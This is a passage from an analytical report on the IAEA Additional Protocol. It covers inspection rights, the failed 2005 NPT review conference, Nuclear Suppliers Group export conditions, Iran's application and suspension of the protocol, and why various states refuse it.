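The protocol also creates a new kind of visit, complementary access, which Jonas and colleagues place somewhere between routine and special inspections. The agency must have a reason for a visit and may not use complementary access "mechanistically or systematically" to check everything a state has declared. What inspectors may do depends on the location.

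| Place | Reason for the visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site | To check selectively for undeclared material or activities | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No exception |
| Mines, stocks of raw uranium, certain waste | Same | Look around, count and sample material, read records | No exception |
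| Nuclear facilities that the state says it has dismantled | To confirm that they are out of use | Same as on a nuclear site | No exception |
| Declared laboratories and equipment factories outside a site | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | It must try to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Anywhere else the agency names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples do not settle the matter | It must try to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means |

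Inspectors normally give 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. If they are already on a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The state must issue inspectors visas within a month of a request, valid for at least a year, so that they can travel at short notice. When the agency has a question about a declaration, it must usually hear the state's explanation before asking to visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

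Environmental sampling works well because handling uranium or plutonium leaves microscopic particles that are hard to clean away. Rafael Grossi reported in the June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that inspectors using complementary access had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran. Iran had kept inspectors out of two of them for months in 2020, so a right of access did not guarantee a prompt visit.

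The Arms Control Association (2026) lists wide-area sampling, the collection of air, water and soil across a large region, among the protocol's tools. Inspectors do not yet have the right to use it, because under the model text they may not seek it until the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

A state that worries about trade secrets, safety or the spread of weapons knowledge can ask for managed access, which lets it take precautions such as covering a machine or switching off a screen before inspectors come in. The agency must still be able to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on there. The state and the agency negotiate how much inspectors need to see for that, so managed access protects legitimate secrets but also gives an uncooperative state grounds to dispute what inspectors may see.

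### The broader conclusion

Each year the agency reports its conclusions about each state. If a state has a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, the agency will conclude at most that its declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If it has both, and a longer evaluation finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency may draw the broader conclusion that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The state also benefits, because the agency can then reduce some routine inspections.

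Many states with protocols still lack the broader conclusion. The IAEA drew it for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements in force during 2024. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the same figure for 2025, with 63 evaluations unfinished. Ukraine has a protocol but again did not receive the conclusion, because inspectors cannot verify some of its declared material during the war with Russia.

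Even the broader conclusion is a judgement, not proof. Hans Blix, who led the agency through most of the reform, told the Board that no system could give absolute assurance that a state was hiding nothing. A state that receives the narrower conclusion is not being accused of anything. Jonas and colleagues explain that Argentina and Brazil receive it because neither has a protocol, although the two countries' joint inspections had raised no problems. The agency still looks for signs of undeclared activity in such states, but it does not report that there is none.

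### The nuclear-weapon states' protocols

A non-nuclear-weapon state that concludes a protocol must accept every measure in the model text, while the five nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept. All five have brought protocols into force, beginning with China in 2002, but these are mainly meant to help the agency detect secret nuclear work in countries that have promised not to build weapons.

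Under its protocol (UK government, 2024), Britain must declare a factory making centrifuge parts only if the work has links with fuel operations in a non-nuclear-weapon state. A factory supplying only British plants could therefore go undeclared. The United States accepted the whole model text but kept the right to exclude activities of direct importance to its national security. India, which is outside the NPT, also has a protocol (IAEA, 2014), and the declarations it describes concern exports.

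These exemptions have some logic, since inspections are not needed to establish that Britain has nuclear weapons. But they leave most of the extra burden on the states that have already renounced such weapons.

### A workshop making centrifuge parts

Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state has a small workshop, far from any reactor, that makes rotor tubes for gas centrifuges. A rotor tube is the thin cylinder that spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the lighter atoms, which can fuel a reactor or, at high concentration, a bomb. The workshop has never held any uranium.

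If the state has no protocol, it need not declare the workshop. Inspectors on routine visits go to agreed points in declared plants, so they would have no reason to visit it. The agency might still learn about it from a satellite image or another government's intelligence, and could then ask for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the agency could seek a special inspection, which may include places without nuclear material.

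The state has to agree to a special inspection. If it refuses, the agency can take the matter to the Board, which can call for urgent access and eventually report the state to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea. That would be a drastic response to a room full of metal tubes that the state was free to make. The agency would also have to persuade the Board that the tubes had some bearing on undeclared uranium. It has hardly ever used special inspections, so a government hiding a workshop could reasonably expect to avoid one.

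With a protocol in force, the state must declare the workshop. The IAEA's *List of Activities Referred to in Article 2.a.(iv) of the Protocol* (1998) begins with the manufacture of rotor tubes and the assembly of centrifuges. If a question arises about the declaration, inspectors can visit on a day's notice and read the production and shipping records. Suppose the records show that 3,000 rotors have left the workshop, but the country's declared enrichment plant has received only 2,000. Breakages and spares might explain some of the difference. The rest could have gone to a second, secret plant, which is what the inspectors most want to find.

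The protocol helps less when a state is building a secret plant, because the state will probably not declare the workshop. The agency must first find the place, perhaps through another government's report that centrifuge components were exported to the company that runs it. It can then name the address and ask to take samples there. The samples may well be clean, because rotors that have never touched uranium leave no uranium dust. If the question remains open, inspectors may look around, and a stack of rotor tubes would be hard to explain. But a day's notice may be long enough to empty a small workshop. The state can also say it cannot provide access and offer something nearby instead. The advantage over a special inspection is that the agency can make the request as an ordinary one, without first asking the Board to declare an emergency. Hiding the workshop would also be a breach, whether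 or not the state had any undeclared uranium.

Iran, which has sites of this kind, applied the protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal without ever ratifying it, and stopped on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025). Attacks in June 2025 hit two known centrifuge manufacturing sites, Karaj and Kalaye Electric. A year later the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the IAEA was not reporting what it had observed of their condition, and urged its Board to require fuller reports. Such reports would be of limited help, because Iran's safeguards agreement alone gives inspectors no routine access to a factory that holds no uranium.

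## The 2005 review conference fails

Secret nuclear programmes in Iraq and North Korea had prompted the Additional Protocol in the 1990s. By May 2005, when 153 of the NPT's 188 parties met in New York for their next review, several more had come to light. The United States wanted to discuss the newly revealed programmes, while most other governments also wanted to discuss the disarmament promises of 1995 and 2000, which the nuclear-weapon states had largely not kept. The parties spent more than half of their four weeks arguing over what to discuss and how, and did not agree on any recommendations.

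### What had changed since 2000

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. It emerged in 2003 that Iran had hidden its uranium enrichment work for 18 years. Libya agreed the same year to give up a secret weapons programme. All three countries had joined the NPT and had help from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The United States and Britain had also invaded Iraq to destroy weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, which must have made American warnings about other countries less credible.

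The United States had meanwhile backed away from the thirteen disarmament steps of 2000. *The 2005 NPT Review Conference and Nuclear Disarmament* (Kurosawa, 2006) traces the retreat. In 2002 American delegates said that their government no longer supported some of the steps, such as the test ban treaty and the treaty limiting missile defences. In 2003 they said it did not support all thirteen, though it still accepted Article VI. In 2004 John Bolton, the under-secretary of state for arms control, told the other parties not to be diverted by "Article VI issues that do not exist". That July, according to *Politics and Protection* (Johnson, 2005), the United States announced that it would negotiate a ban on producing fissile material only if the ban had no verification, although the 2000 text had called for a verifiable one.

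The American ambassador, Jackie Sanders, argued in her country's defence that a review conference's declarations cannot amend the treaty or add to its obligations. This is correct, but the United States had joined the consensus on the 2000 document five years earlier, and it was itself asking other states for things the treaty does not require, including limits on enrichment. According to the United Nations summary records, South Africa's delegate warned that states which keep reopening old undertakings give others grounds to withdraw from their own.

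### Ten lost working days

The parties disagreed over one agenda item, number 16, which covered their review of how the treaty was working. In 2000, the same item had called for a review "taking into account" what the parties had adopted in 1995. Following that pattern, the 2005 agenda would have mentioned what they adopted in both 1995 and 2000. The United States objected at the last preparatory meeting, in 2004, and the meeting ended without an agenda for the conference.

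Johnson and Kurosawa both report that the United States refused to accept the 2000 outcome as a basis for the review. *Keeping the NPT Together*, du Preez's interview with the conference's president, Sergio Duarte of Brazil, includes a milder account in its editors' notes. According to those notes, the United States wanted the agenda to mention "recent developments", presumably Iran's programme, as well as the earlier outcomes. Johnson and Kurosawa's account fits better with what the United States did next.

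The Indonesian chair of the 2004 meeting had suggested that the agenda list by date every conference with an agreed outcome: 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2000. The United States turned this down, then accepted it shortly before the 2005 conference opened, but by then Egypt rejected it. Egypt wanted the agenda to emphasize 1995 and 2000, and by rejecting the list it risked an agenda that mentioned neither.

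The conference opened on Monday 2 May with no agenda. On Friday Duarte proposed one in which item 16 did not mention any earlier conference. In an accompanying statement, he promised a review "in the light of the decisions and the resolution of previous Conferences", in which any party could raise any issue. Egypt asked him to replace "in the light of" with "taking into account", and to add "and the outcomes" after "resolution".

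The second change was the important one because, without the word "outcomes", a delegate could argue that the review did not cover the thirteen steps. The 1995 conference had adopted decisions and a resolution, but the thirteen steps were in the final document adopted by the 2000 conference. Duarte did not put the amendment to the meeting. He said he regretted the lack of consensus and went back to private talks.

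On the evening of 11 May the parties adopted his wording unchanged, with an asterisk linking item 16 to his statement. Malaysia then read a statement for the NAM, which named both 1995 and 2000. Egypt had gained nothing in the agreed text, only a declaration by its own side. Even that was disputed in the last week, when Britain denied that the asterisk covered the NAM's statement. The drafters replaced the text of the NAM's statement in the final report with a reference to the document.

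The parties next quarrelled over subcommittees. The NAM wanted one on disarmament and another on negative security assurances. Duarte persuaded it to accept a single subcommittee for both, but the United States objected to any mention of the assurances in the subcommittee's title or mandate. Between the evening of 11 May and the morning of 17 May, the full conference met formally only once, for ten minutes, to fill vacant posts. The parties settled the matter on 18 May, with the assurances included.

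Kurosawa writes that the main committees, where the detailed negotiation takes place, should have started on 5 May. They started on 19 May, ten working days late:

| Dates | Working days lost | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 May | 2 | Which earlier conferences the agenda should mention |
| 9–11 May | 3 | Egypt's amendments to Duarte's statement |
| 12–18 May | 5 | Subcommittees, mainly whether one could discuss security assurances |

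Egypt's amendments therefore account for three of the ten days, although Egypt had also contributed to the earlier delay by refusing the list of dates. The dispute between the United States and the NAM over subcommittees took up more time than Egypt's amendments but has attracted much less attention. Delegates went on giving their opening speeches during the ten days, but the committees had only five working days left, from 19 to 25 May, to negotiate on everything from warheads to reactor fuel.

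### What the United States, Egypt and Iran each blocked

None of the three committees agreed on a text, but the disarmament committee did send its chairman's papers to the full conference, with a note that they did not fully reflect the views of all states. The American delegation had asked to delete most of the disarmament draft, including the nuclear powers' "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. It also refused to endorse the test ban treaty, which ended an attempt by the five nuclear-weapon states to issue a joint statement.

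Johnson thinks the United States did its main damage before the conference, by contesting the 2000 outcome, and then kept fairly quiet while others quarrelled. The US had let the press know that it did not much mind whether the conference reached any agreement. In her closing speech, Sanders said the meeting had "broken new ground" by discussing violations and withdrawal in detail.

Iran had the narrower aim of keeping out any text that suggested it had broken the rules. A draft in the committee on inspections urged it to ratify the Additional Protocol and keep its enrichment work suspended. Iran insisted on deleting the whole paragraph and stopped the draft from going forward. On other matters its large delegation was helpful and friendly. Iran also benefited because Brazil, Japan, France and Britain all enriched uranium or extracted plutonium, or planned to, and were reluctant to see the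 conference adopt limits that applied to everyone.

Egypt's conduct is harder to explain. It and Iran blocked the text on regional questions, including the Middle East. The committee on nuclear energy had failed to take up an Egyptian paper on bringing in the states outside the treaty, above all Israel, and Egypt then refused to let the chair attach a paper on withdrawal from the treaty. The chair gave up the withdrawal paper to save the rest of the report, but the United States then blocked the rest.

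Johnson considers Egypt's tactics inept at times but its motives better than those of the other two. Egypt had helped persuade Arab states to accept the 1995 package, and it could not easily accept an agenda that played down the Middle East resolution. But its methods alienated friends. The New Agenda Coalition, which had won the thirteen steps in 2000, had almost collapsed by 2005, with two of its members, Egypt and Sweden, barely on speaking terms.

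On 27 May the conference adopted a "Final Document" that recorded its meetings, officers and papers. The disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will (2005) said it did not contain "an iota" of substantive recommendations.

### How people divided the blame

*Repairing the Nonproliferation Regime*, an Arms Control Association editorial written just after the conference, blames the failure mainly on the Bush administration's policies. Johnson spreads the blame more widely. Besides the three main blockers, she faults Britain for shielding the United States, and both the European Union and the NAM for arriving with long position papers and no strategy. She also faults Duarte for letting the meeting drift, and believes he should have put Egypt's amendment to the conference and made any objectors explain themselves in public.

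Duarte declined to name culprits when du Preez interviewed him. He blamed mistrust and a lack of will to negotiate, and said that forcing a decision on one or a few states would have divided the parties further. But Johnson was asking for an open debate rather than a vote, and a debate would at least have put on record which governments objected to the word "outcomes" and why.

The closing speeches, in the United Nations records, show how differently the delegates saw it:

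- Cuba and Iran blamed the United States, and Iran said that Washington had wanted the conference to fail.
- Canada complained of "procedural brinkmanship" and of intransigence by "more than one State". It added that governments which discard commitments whenever they prove inconvenient will never build international cooperation.
- The European Union regretted that some states had prevented the proposals on inspections and nuclear energy from going forward as those on disarmament had.
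- Chile blamed the practice of consensus for leaving the majority powerless.

Canada's speech is the most telling of these, because Canada is an American ally protected by American nuclear weapons, yet it defended the same past agreements as the NAM.

### Resentment or an American retreat

States without nuclear weapons may have been revolting against unequal rules in 2005, or most of them may have been content with the rules as they stood in 2000 and objected only when the United States went back on the agreed text. The agenda dispute alone cannot settle which, because a government with either motive would have insisted on mentioning the 2000 agreement. The motives would have been easier to tell apart if the United States had reaffirmed the thirteen steps. States that mainly resented the inequality would then have demanded more, such as deadlines for disarmament, while states that mainly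 objected to the American retreat would have been largely satisfied.

Much of the evidence points to the United States' retreat from its earlier commitments as the reason the conference failed. In the agenda dispute, Egypt and the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) asked for recognition of a text that Washington had already accepted, and that let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons with no deadline for disarmament. The NAM also gave way on the agenda's wording and on the number of subcommittees. According to Johnson, important NAM states signalled that they preferred no document to one that weakened the earlier promises. By blocking a weaker text, they kept the 2000 commitments on paper, though they did nothing to get them carried out. Kurosawa found that almost every state treated the earlier outcomes as relevant, and that only the United States avoided mentioning them at all.

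There are also signs of a deeper grievance. Duarte recalled that several parties regretted having made the treaty permanent in 1995, and that others would not make the Additional Protocol compulsory without progress in other areas. Egypt also turned down the list of dates even after the United States had made a concession on the agenda by accepting it. But Egypt's main concern seems to have been Israel and the promise made to the Arab states, which is a more specific complaint than resentment of the five nuclear powers' privileges.

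Iran had a third motive, which was to protect its enrichment programme. Even if the conference had started on time and the United States had endorsed all thirteen steps, Iran could have vetoed any final document that criticised it. The other parties would have had to drop the criticism or soften it a great deal. The committees' results also suggest that disarmament was only part of the problem. In 1990 and 1995 the committees on inspections and nuclear energy agreed on their reports, while the one on disarmament did not. In 2005 all three failed to agree, partly for lack of time and partly because of newer disputes about Iran, Israel and withdrawal.

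The governments' instructions to their delegates would help settle the question, especially if they showed whether Egypt could have accepted a text that was firm on disarmament but weak on Israel. Without them, the closest thing to a test is the 2010 conference, when the US government again supported disarmament and the parties agreed on a final document. This fits the view that the American retreat mattered a great deal in 2005, though the change of government in Washington was not the only difference between the two meetings.

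## The dispute over making the Additional Protocol compulsory, 2004 to 2026

At the 2005 review conference, Iran blocked a text urging it to ratify the Additional Protocol. No meeting that worked by consensus was likely to make the protocol compulsory, and the United States was already trying to do so through the countries that sell nuclear technology. If they supplied only states with a protocol, a government that wanted reactors would have to accept one, even if it objected in principle. The suppliers negotiated for seven years and agreed on a much narrower condition, with an exception for Argentina and Brazil.

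### President Bush's proposals

In a speech in Washington in February 2004, after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, George W. Bush proposed that exporters sell equipment for civilian nuclear programmes only to states that had signed the Additional Protocol. He also wanted exporters to refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Countries that gave up such plants would be able to buy reactor fuel reliably and at a reasonable price. *Nuclear Politics of Denial* (Pretorius, 2013), a study of South Africa's part in the dispute, traces the later talks back to this speech.

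The protocol condition would have treated all buyers without nuclear weapons alike, but the ban on new enrichment plants would have limited the technology to countries that already had it in 2004. That would have added another division between haves and have-nots to the one in the NPT, whose Article IV promises every party "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Pretorius thinks the NAM had some reason to see the protocol as part of a wider plan to restrict sensitive technology to a few countries, because both proposals came in the same speech. The United States probably added to this suspicion by not bringing its own protocol into force until January 2009.

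### Talks among the exporters

Bush took his proposals to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of exporting states that agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology. They formed it in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test, and it had 46 members by 2010. Members adopt its guidelines by consensus. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they serve a commercial purpose, because a country that refuses a sale on its own loses the business to a competitor.

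Since 1978 the guidelines had asked members to exercise "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, without defining the term. Most members rejected an outright ban, and American insistence on one held up the talks for four years. The doubters included rich allies of the United States. Canada, Spain, South Korea, the Netherlands and Switzerland worried that tighter limits would hurt their nuclear industries. Canada, Spain and Switzerland also disliked a plan to sell enrichment plants only as "black boxes", which the buyer could operate but not copy or improve. None of these countries belonged to the NAM, and all had accepted the protocol, so their objections had more to do with business than with resentment of the inspectors.

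In 2008 the United States agreed to replace the ban with a list of criteria. Some were factual, such as whether the buyer belonged to the NPT and had a protocol in force, while others required judgement, such as whether the buyer was stable. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa opposed the protocol criterion. Argentina and Brazil were the only members of the group that had refused to sign a protocol, so the rule they were helping to write would have excluded them as buyers.

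A draft of November 2008 addressed Brazil's and Argentina's objections by accepting either an Additional Protocol or a regional arrangement, approved by the IAEA, that "operates to achieve the same objective". Only two regional arrangements qualified. Euratom, the European one, had already concluded a protocol, so the alternative was useful only to members of the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Pretorius describes a trade in which the two countries got their exception and stopped opposing the condition for everyone else.

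That left South Africa isolated until Turkey unexpectedly joined it in opposing the draft. Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, reports that Turkey had complained in 2009 about the stability criterion, fearing that exporters would treat it as a Middle Eastern country and refuse to sell to it. In June 2010 Turkey broadened its objection to any restriction beyond those in the NPT. Some members offered to drop the stability criterion, but Turkey said this would not be enough.

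The G8, a group of large industrial powers, had been applying the draft among themselves since 2009, so the deadlock had little practical effect. The more important loss was Bush's original idea of requiring the protocol for all nuclear trade. The NSG had put off discussing this until it finished with enrichment and reprocessing, and it has not adopted such a condition since.

### The wording of 2010

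While the exporters argued, the NPT's parties adopted an action plan at their 2010 review conference. It encourages states without a protocol to conclude one as soon as possible, and to apply it provisionally until it enters into force. The conference's final document says that concluding a protocol is a sovereign decision, but that a protocol is a legal obligation once in force. The plan defers applying comprehensive agreements and protocols to all states until nuclear weapons have been completely eliminated.

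Ten governments known as the Vienna Group, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, had wanted exporters to insist on the protocol, but the plan asks them only to consider whether a buyer has brought its IAEA safeguards obligations into force. A state with no protocol could meet that test. Brazil told the same conference that it would not sign the protocol without more progress on disarmament, including a timetable. The conference recommended the protocol but confirmed in writing that states were free to refuse it.

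### The Argentine-Brazilian alternative

The NSG finally agreed on its rule at Noordwijk in the Netherlands on 24 June 2011. Under the rule, suppliers should authorise enrichment and reprocessing sales only when the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", is carrying out "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". These agreements may include a regional accounting arrangement that the IAEA's Board has approved.

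The drafters had in mind ABACC, which Argentina and Brazil set up in 1991. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, often together with the IAEA, under a four-way agreement that works much like an ordinary comprehensive agreement. An inspector from a neighbouring country with its own enrichment programme knows what to look for and has reason to be thorough. But ABACC checks the material that the two governments declare, and it gives the IAEA no right to visit undeclared places except through a special inspection.

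Jonas and colleagues, one of whom chaired the NSG's consultative group, accept that ABACC is no substitute for a protocol. They say the exporters never meant to call it one, and were comfortable with Argentina and Brazil because the two countries inspected each other, had a long record without problems and already had the technology. That is a reasonable judgement about those two countries, but an odd basis for a general rule. Hibbs had warned that the earlier draft treated an institution and a set of inspection rights as the same thing.

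The words "pending this" allowed both sides to claim success. American officials took them to mean that the exporters expected a protocol in due course and would keep the matter under review. Brazil's foreign ministry announced that the NSG now recognised ABACC as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol", according to a Carnegie Endowment article for ABACC's 25th anniversary. The English text favours the American reading, since "pending" implies that a protocol will eventually follow. But the text sets no date, and neither Brazil nor Argentina has signed a protocol in the fifteen years since.

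### Different reasons for refusing

Brazil has given the most reasons for refusing the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting it without significant nuclear disarmament. In 2010 its minister of strategic affairs called the protocol a tool of industrial espionage. Other Brazilians have argued that their constitution and the Treaty of Tlatelolco already prohibit nuclear weapons. That is true, but these prohibitions do not help inspectors check compliance.

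Brazil worries about secrets because its navy developed the country's centrifuges and is building a nuclear-powered submarine, which the NPT permits. In 2004 Brazil quarrelled with the IAEA over panels that hid the centrifuges at a new plant from inspectors. Under an Additional Protocol, Brazil could continue the submarine programme but would have to declare related workshops and fuel research and let inspectors visit them. Managed access would let it cover sensitive equipment during those visits. Hibbs adds that Brazil has another motive to resist a protocol because it would have to disclose old radioactive waste, which could reveal undeclared work from the period of military rule.

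Events have partly tested the disarmament argument. In 2010 Brazilian officials warned that they would be less likely to accept the protocol if the United States failed to ratify New START. The Senate approved the treaty that December, and Brazil still did not sign the protocol. The officials may have meant what they said, since one modest treaty is much less than the timetable Brazil had asked for. But the Carnegie Endowment article concludes that disarmament is not the main concern of either Brazil or Argentina. Both remember American pressure on suppliers in the 1970s and 1980s and fear losing access to technology again. Argentina has said little in public, and it has an obvious reason not to accept the protocol before Brazil does.

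Egypt will not accept the Additional Protocol, or any other new non-proliferation commitment, until Israel's nuclear weapons receive international attention. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and, according to Pretorius, was in good standing with the IAEA. Egypt's objection would presumably remain even if the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed completely, since Israel is not one of them.

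South Africa accepted the protocol in 2002. Its chief delegate, Abdul Minty, called it "an indispensable instrument" at the 2010 review conference, while his government was campaigning against making it a condition of trade. He told Pretorius in a 2011 interview that South Africa objected to the exception for Argentina and Brazil, not to the protocol itself. South Africa considered it hypocritical to demand the protocol of everyone else while excusing two of the group's own members.

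This explains South Africa's position after 2008, but the country had opposed the condition before anyone drafted the exception, for more mixed reasons. Apart from Belarus, it was the only NAM member in the NSG, and it had to justify its votes to the rest of the movement, including Egypt, which the condition would have excluded. It also has large uranium deposits and wanted to keep the option of enriching the uranium itself. The final text served both interests because it lets other regions copy ABACC, at least in theory, although South Africa and Egypt have not done so.

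Turkey's motives were commercial too. It had an Additional Protocol and belonged to NATO, but it feared that other exporters would refuse to supply it because of the region it was in.

Of these five countries, only Brazil made nuclear disarmament central to its refusal, and it had other reasons too. All five disliked letting a group of sellers decide which of their treaty rights they could use. That is a grievance about unequal rules, but it differs from the complaint that five other states have the bomb.

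### The row over the state-level concept

Member states next argued over whether the IAEA was introducing parts of the protocol without asking them. The dispute became serious in 2012 and concerned the "state-level concept", which the agency had developed from its 1990s practice of evaluating each country as a whole.

Under the older method, the agency inspected similar plants in similar ways wherever they were. Under the state-level concept, it works out how a particular country could obtain material for a bomb and puts most of its effort into checking the most likely routes. It would inspect a country with a reprocessing plant differently from one that only imports reactor fuel. The agency also uses information from other governments. Its budget had not kept up with the number of plants it had to inspect, so it had a practical reason to stop spreading inspectors evenly.

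Critics thought the method gave agency officials too much discretion. Brazil asked what would count as "safeguards-related information" and how the agency would use intelligence from third parties. It also objected that a factor such as a state's "level of cooperation" was subjective. The agency might hold a state's lawful refusal of the protocol against that state. Argentina complained that the presentation was unclear and inconsistent. Russia, which has little to fear from inspectors, was among the loudest critics, so the dispute was not simply between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

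The agency's staff consulted the member states at length and issued a longer explanation in 2014. They confirmed that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not replace the protocol, and they promised to analyse technical routes to a bomb without guessing at a government's intentions. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, this met Brazil's main concerns, and Brazilian diplomats praised the consultations as unprecedented.

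That outcome suggests that much of the opposition was to how the agency had handled the change in inspection practice. Brazil had refused the protocol for fifteen years, yet it largely accepted this change once the agency explained the limits and put them in writing. The suspicion remains, however, and the NAM still quotes an IAEA resolution requiring close consultation with each state on these methods.

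### The Non-Aligned Movement's case

The movement set out its position in the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT's *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper for the 2026 review conference. It makes three main points:

- Legal duties and voluntary confidence-building measures are different things, and nobody should turn the second into the first.
- Additional inspection measures must not reduce the rights of states that have already "renounced the nuclear-weapon option".
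- The five nuclear-weapon states should accept full inspection of their own nuclear facilities.

The paper also says exporters should not restrict sales to any NPT party that has a comprehensive agreement, which would rule out the NSG's condition. It never mentions the Additional Protocol by name, perhaps because so many of the movement's members have one. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 51 states without nuclear weapons that had no protocol in force at the end of 2024. Even if all of them belonged to the NAM, more than half of the movement's 120 or so members would still have accepted the protocol. South Africa, which accepts the protocol but opposes making it compulsory, is therefore closer to the NAM's usual practice than Brazil is.

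The usual reply is that comprehensive safeguards agreements are poor at detecting hidden nuclear work. Jonas and colleagues argue that without a protocol, the IAEA cannot fully confirm that a state is keeping its NPT promise. On this view, the protocol is how the IAEA checks an obligation the state already has, and a state that refuses it is withholding evidence.

The NAM is right on the law, as the parties accepted in 2010. Supporters answer that a condition of sale leaves states free to refuse the protocol, since no government has to buy an enrichment plant. That argument works for the 2011 rule, which concerns a technology few countries want. It would have been much less convincing for Bush's original proposal, under which a developing country could not have imported even a power reactor without a protocol. Such a country's freedom to refuse would have been only nominal, and it could fairly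 have questioned whether the proposal respected Article IV.

The argument from renunciation is weaker. States without nuclear weapons have promised not to build them, but inspections exist to check whether they are keeping that promise, and Iraq and Libya made it and broke it. The argument makes more sense as a claim about whose turn it is to act. These states have already taken on one set of duties, so before they accept another they can reasonably ask the five nuclear-weapon states to do something. But a government that declines a protocol for this reason also denies reassurance to its neighbours, who are not responsible for the American or Russian arsenal.

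The demand for full inspection of the five rests on practical aims as well as fairness. *Verification* (2025), a companion paper by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, calls for inspections to check that the five are not helping other states to get weapons, and to provide baseline data for disarmament. Both aims are sensible, and nobody could verify deep cuts without knowing how much fissile material each country had to begin with. But full inspection would be expensive, because the five have many large plants, and the IAEA already relies on voluntary contributions for some of its inspection work.

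The supporters also slightly overstate their case in their reply. The agency can already look for undeclared material under a comprehensive agreement, but without a protocol it has no routine way to go and look. That is a large gap, and the NAM's paper has no proposal for filling it.

### Iran's two periods under the protocol

Iran's case shows the protocol's value and how little a provisional commitment to it binds a state. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it, without ratifying it, until February 2006, when the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. It resumed applying the protocol in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with six major powers, but later stopped again. Accounts that give different dates for when Iran stopped may be referring to different occasions.

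The United States left the deal in 2018, but Iran went on applying the protocol for almost three more years. In a letter of 15 February 2021, Iran gave eight days' notice that it would stop on 23 February, and listed the protocol among its "voluntary transparency measures" (IAEA, 2021). Iran thus used the NAM's distinction between duties and voluntary steps to end the visits in which inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared places. It did so more than four years before the attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025. Ratifying the protocol would have made leaving it harder, but Iran could still have broken the agreement or withdrawn from the NPT.

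### Who has accepted it, and why

When Hibbs wrote in August 2010, 101 states had an Additional Protocol, and 146 now have one in force. Of the 144 states that had one in June 2025, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA (2025), and the other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Growth has slowed to one or two states a year, and the states still without one are either very small or determined to stay out.

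Hibbs listed six countries with significant nuclear activities and no protocol: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. None has brought one into force since. The other important holdouts are Iran, Saudi Arabia and Algeria. Algeria signed a protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

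In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the American political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons offers an explanation for the pattern. She argues that states join non-proliferation agreements largely because the United States works to persuade them, using methods that range from diplomatic visits to threats. In her view, governments with close ties to the American-led order need the least persuading. Australia fits her account well, since it had a protocol in force by December 1997, seven months after the IAEA approved the model text. Algeria's slow progress also fits, since it is not an American ally.

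Egypt and Saudi Arabia fit Gibbons's explanation less well, because both have been American security partners for decades. But the United States has wanted other things from them, such as peace with Israel and a steady oil supply, and it may never have been willing to press them hard on inspections. If Gibbons is right, adoption depends more on American effort than on whether non-nuclear states think the NPT is fair, so continued American pressure would matter more to the protocol's future than the NAM's working papers.

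### The exemption for India

The United States was making exceptions before the NSG had agreed on its rule. From 2005 the Bush administration set out to bring India into the legal nuclear trade, although India had never joined the NPT and kept many of its plants outside inspection. NSG guidelines required buyers to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In 2008, at American urging, the group waived this requirement for India, whose 1974 nuclear test had prompted the group's creation.

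India concluded a protocol the following year. It covers exports but omits most of the rest of the model text, including the provisions on research, uranium production and complementary access. It therefore gave the IAEA no right to look for undeclared nuclear work. India thus got access to nuclear trade on easier terms than a country such as Egypt, which had renounced nuclear weapons and let inspectors see all its declared material.

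The waiver was the objectors' best argument, but they had allowed it. The NSG decides by consensus, so any one of Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Turkey could have blocked it. The waiver also brought the United States less than its supporters had hoped. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), no American company has sold India a reactor since.

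### The Saudi agreement of 2026

American law requires an agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before major nuclear exports. Saudi Arabia sought one for more than a decade, and successive administrations asked it to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment. As a senator, Marco Rubio co-wrote a bill that would have made both conditions mandatory. In July 2026, when Rubio was secretary of state, the two countries signed an agreement without either condition.

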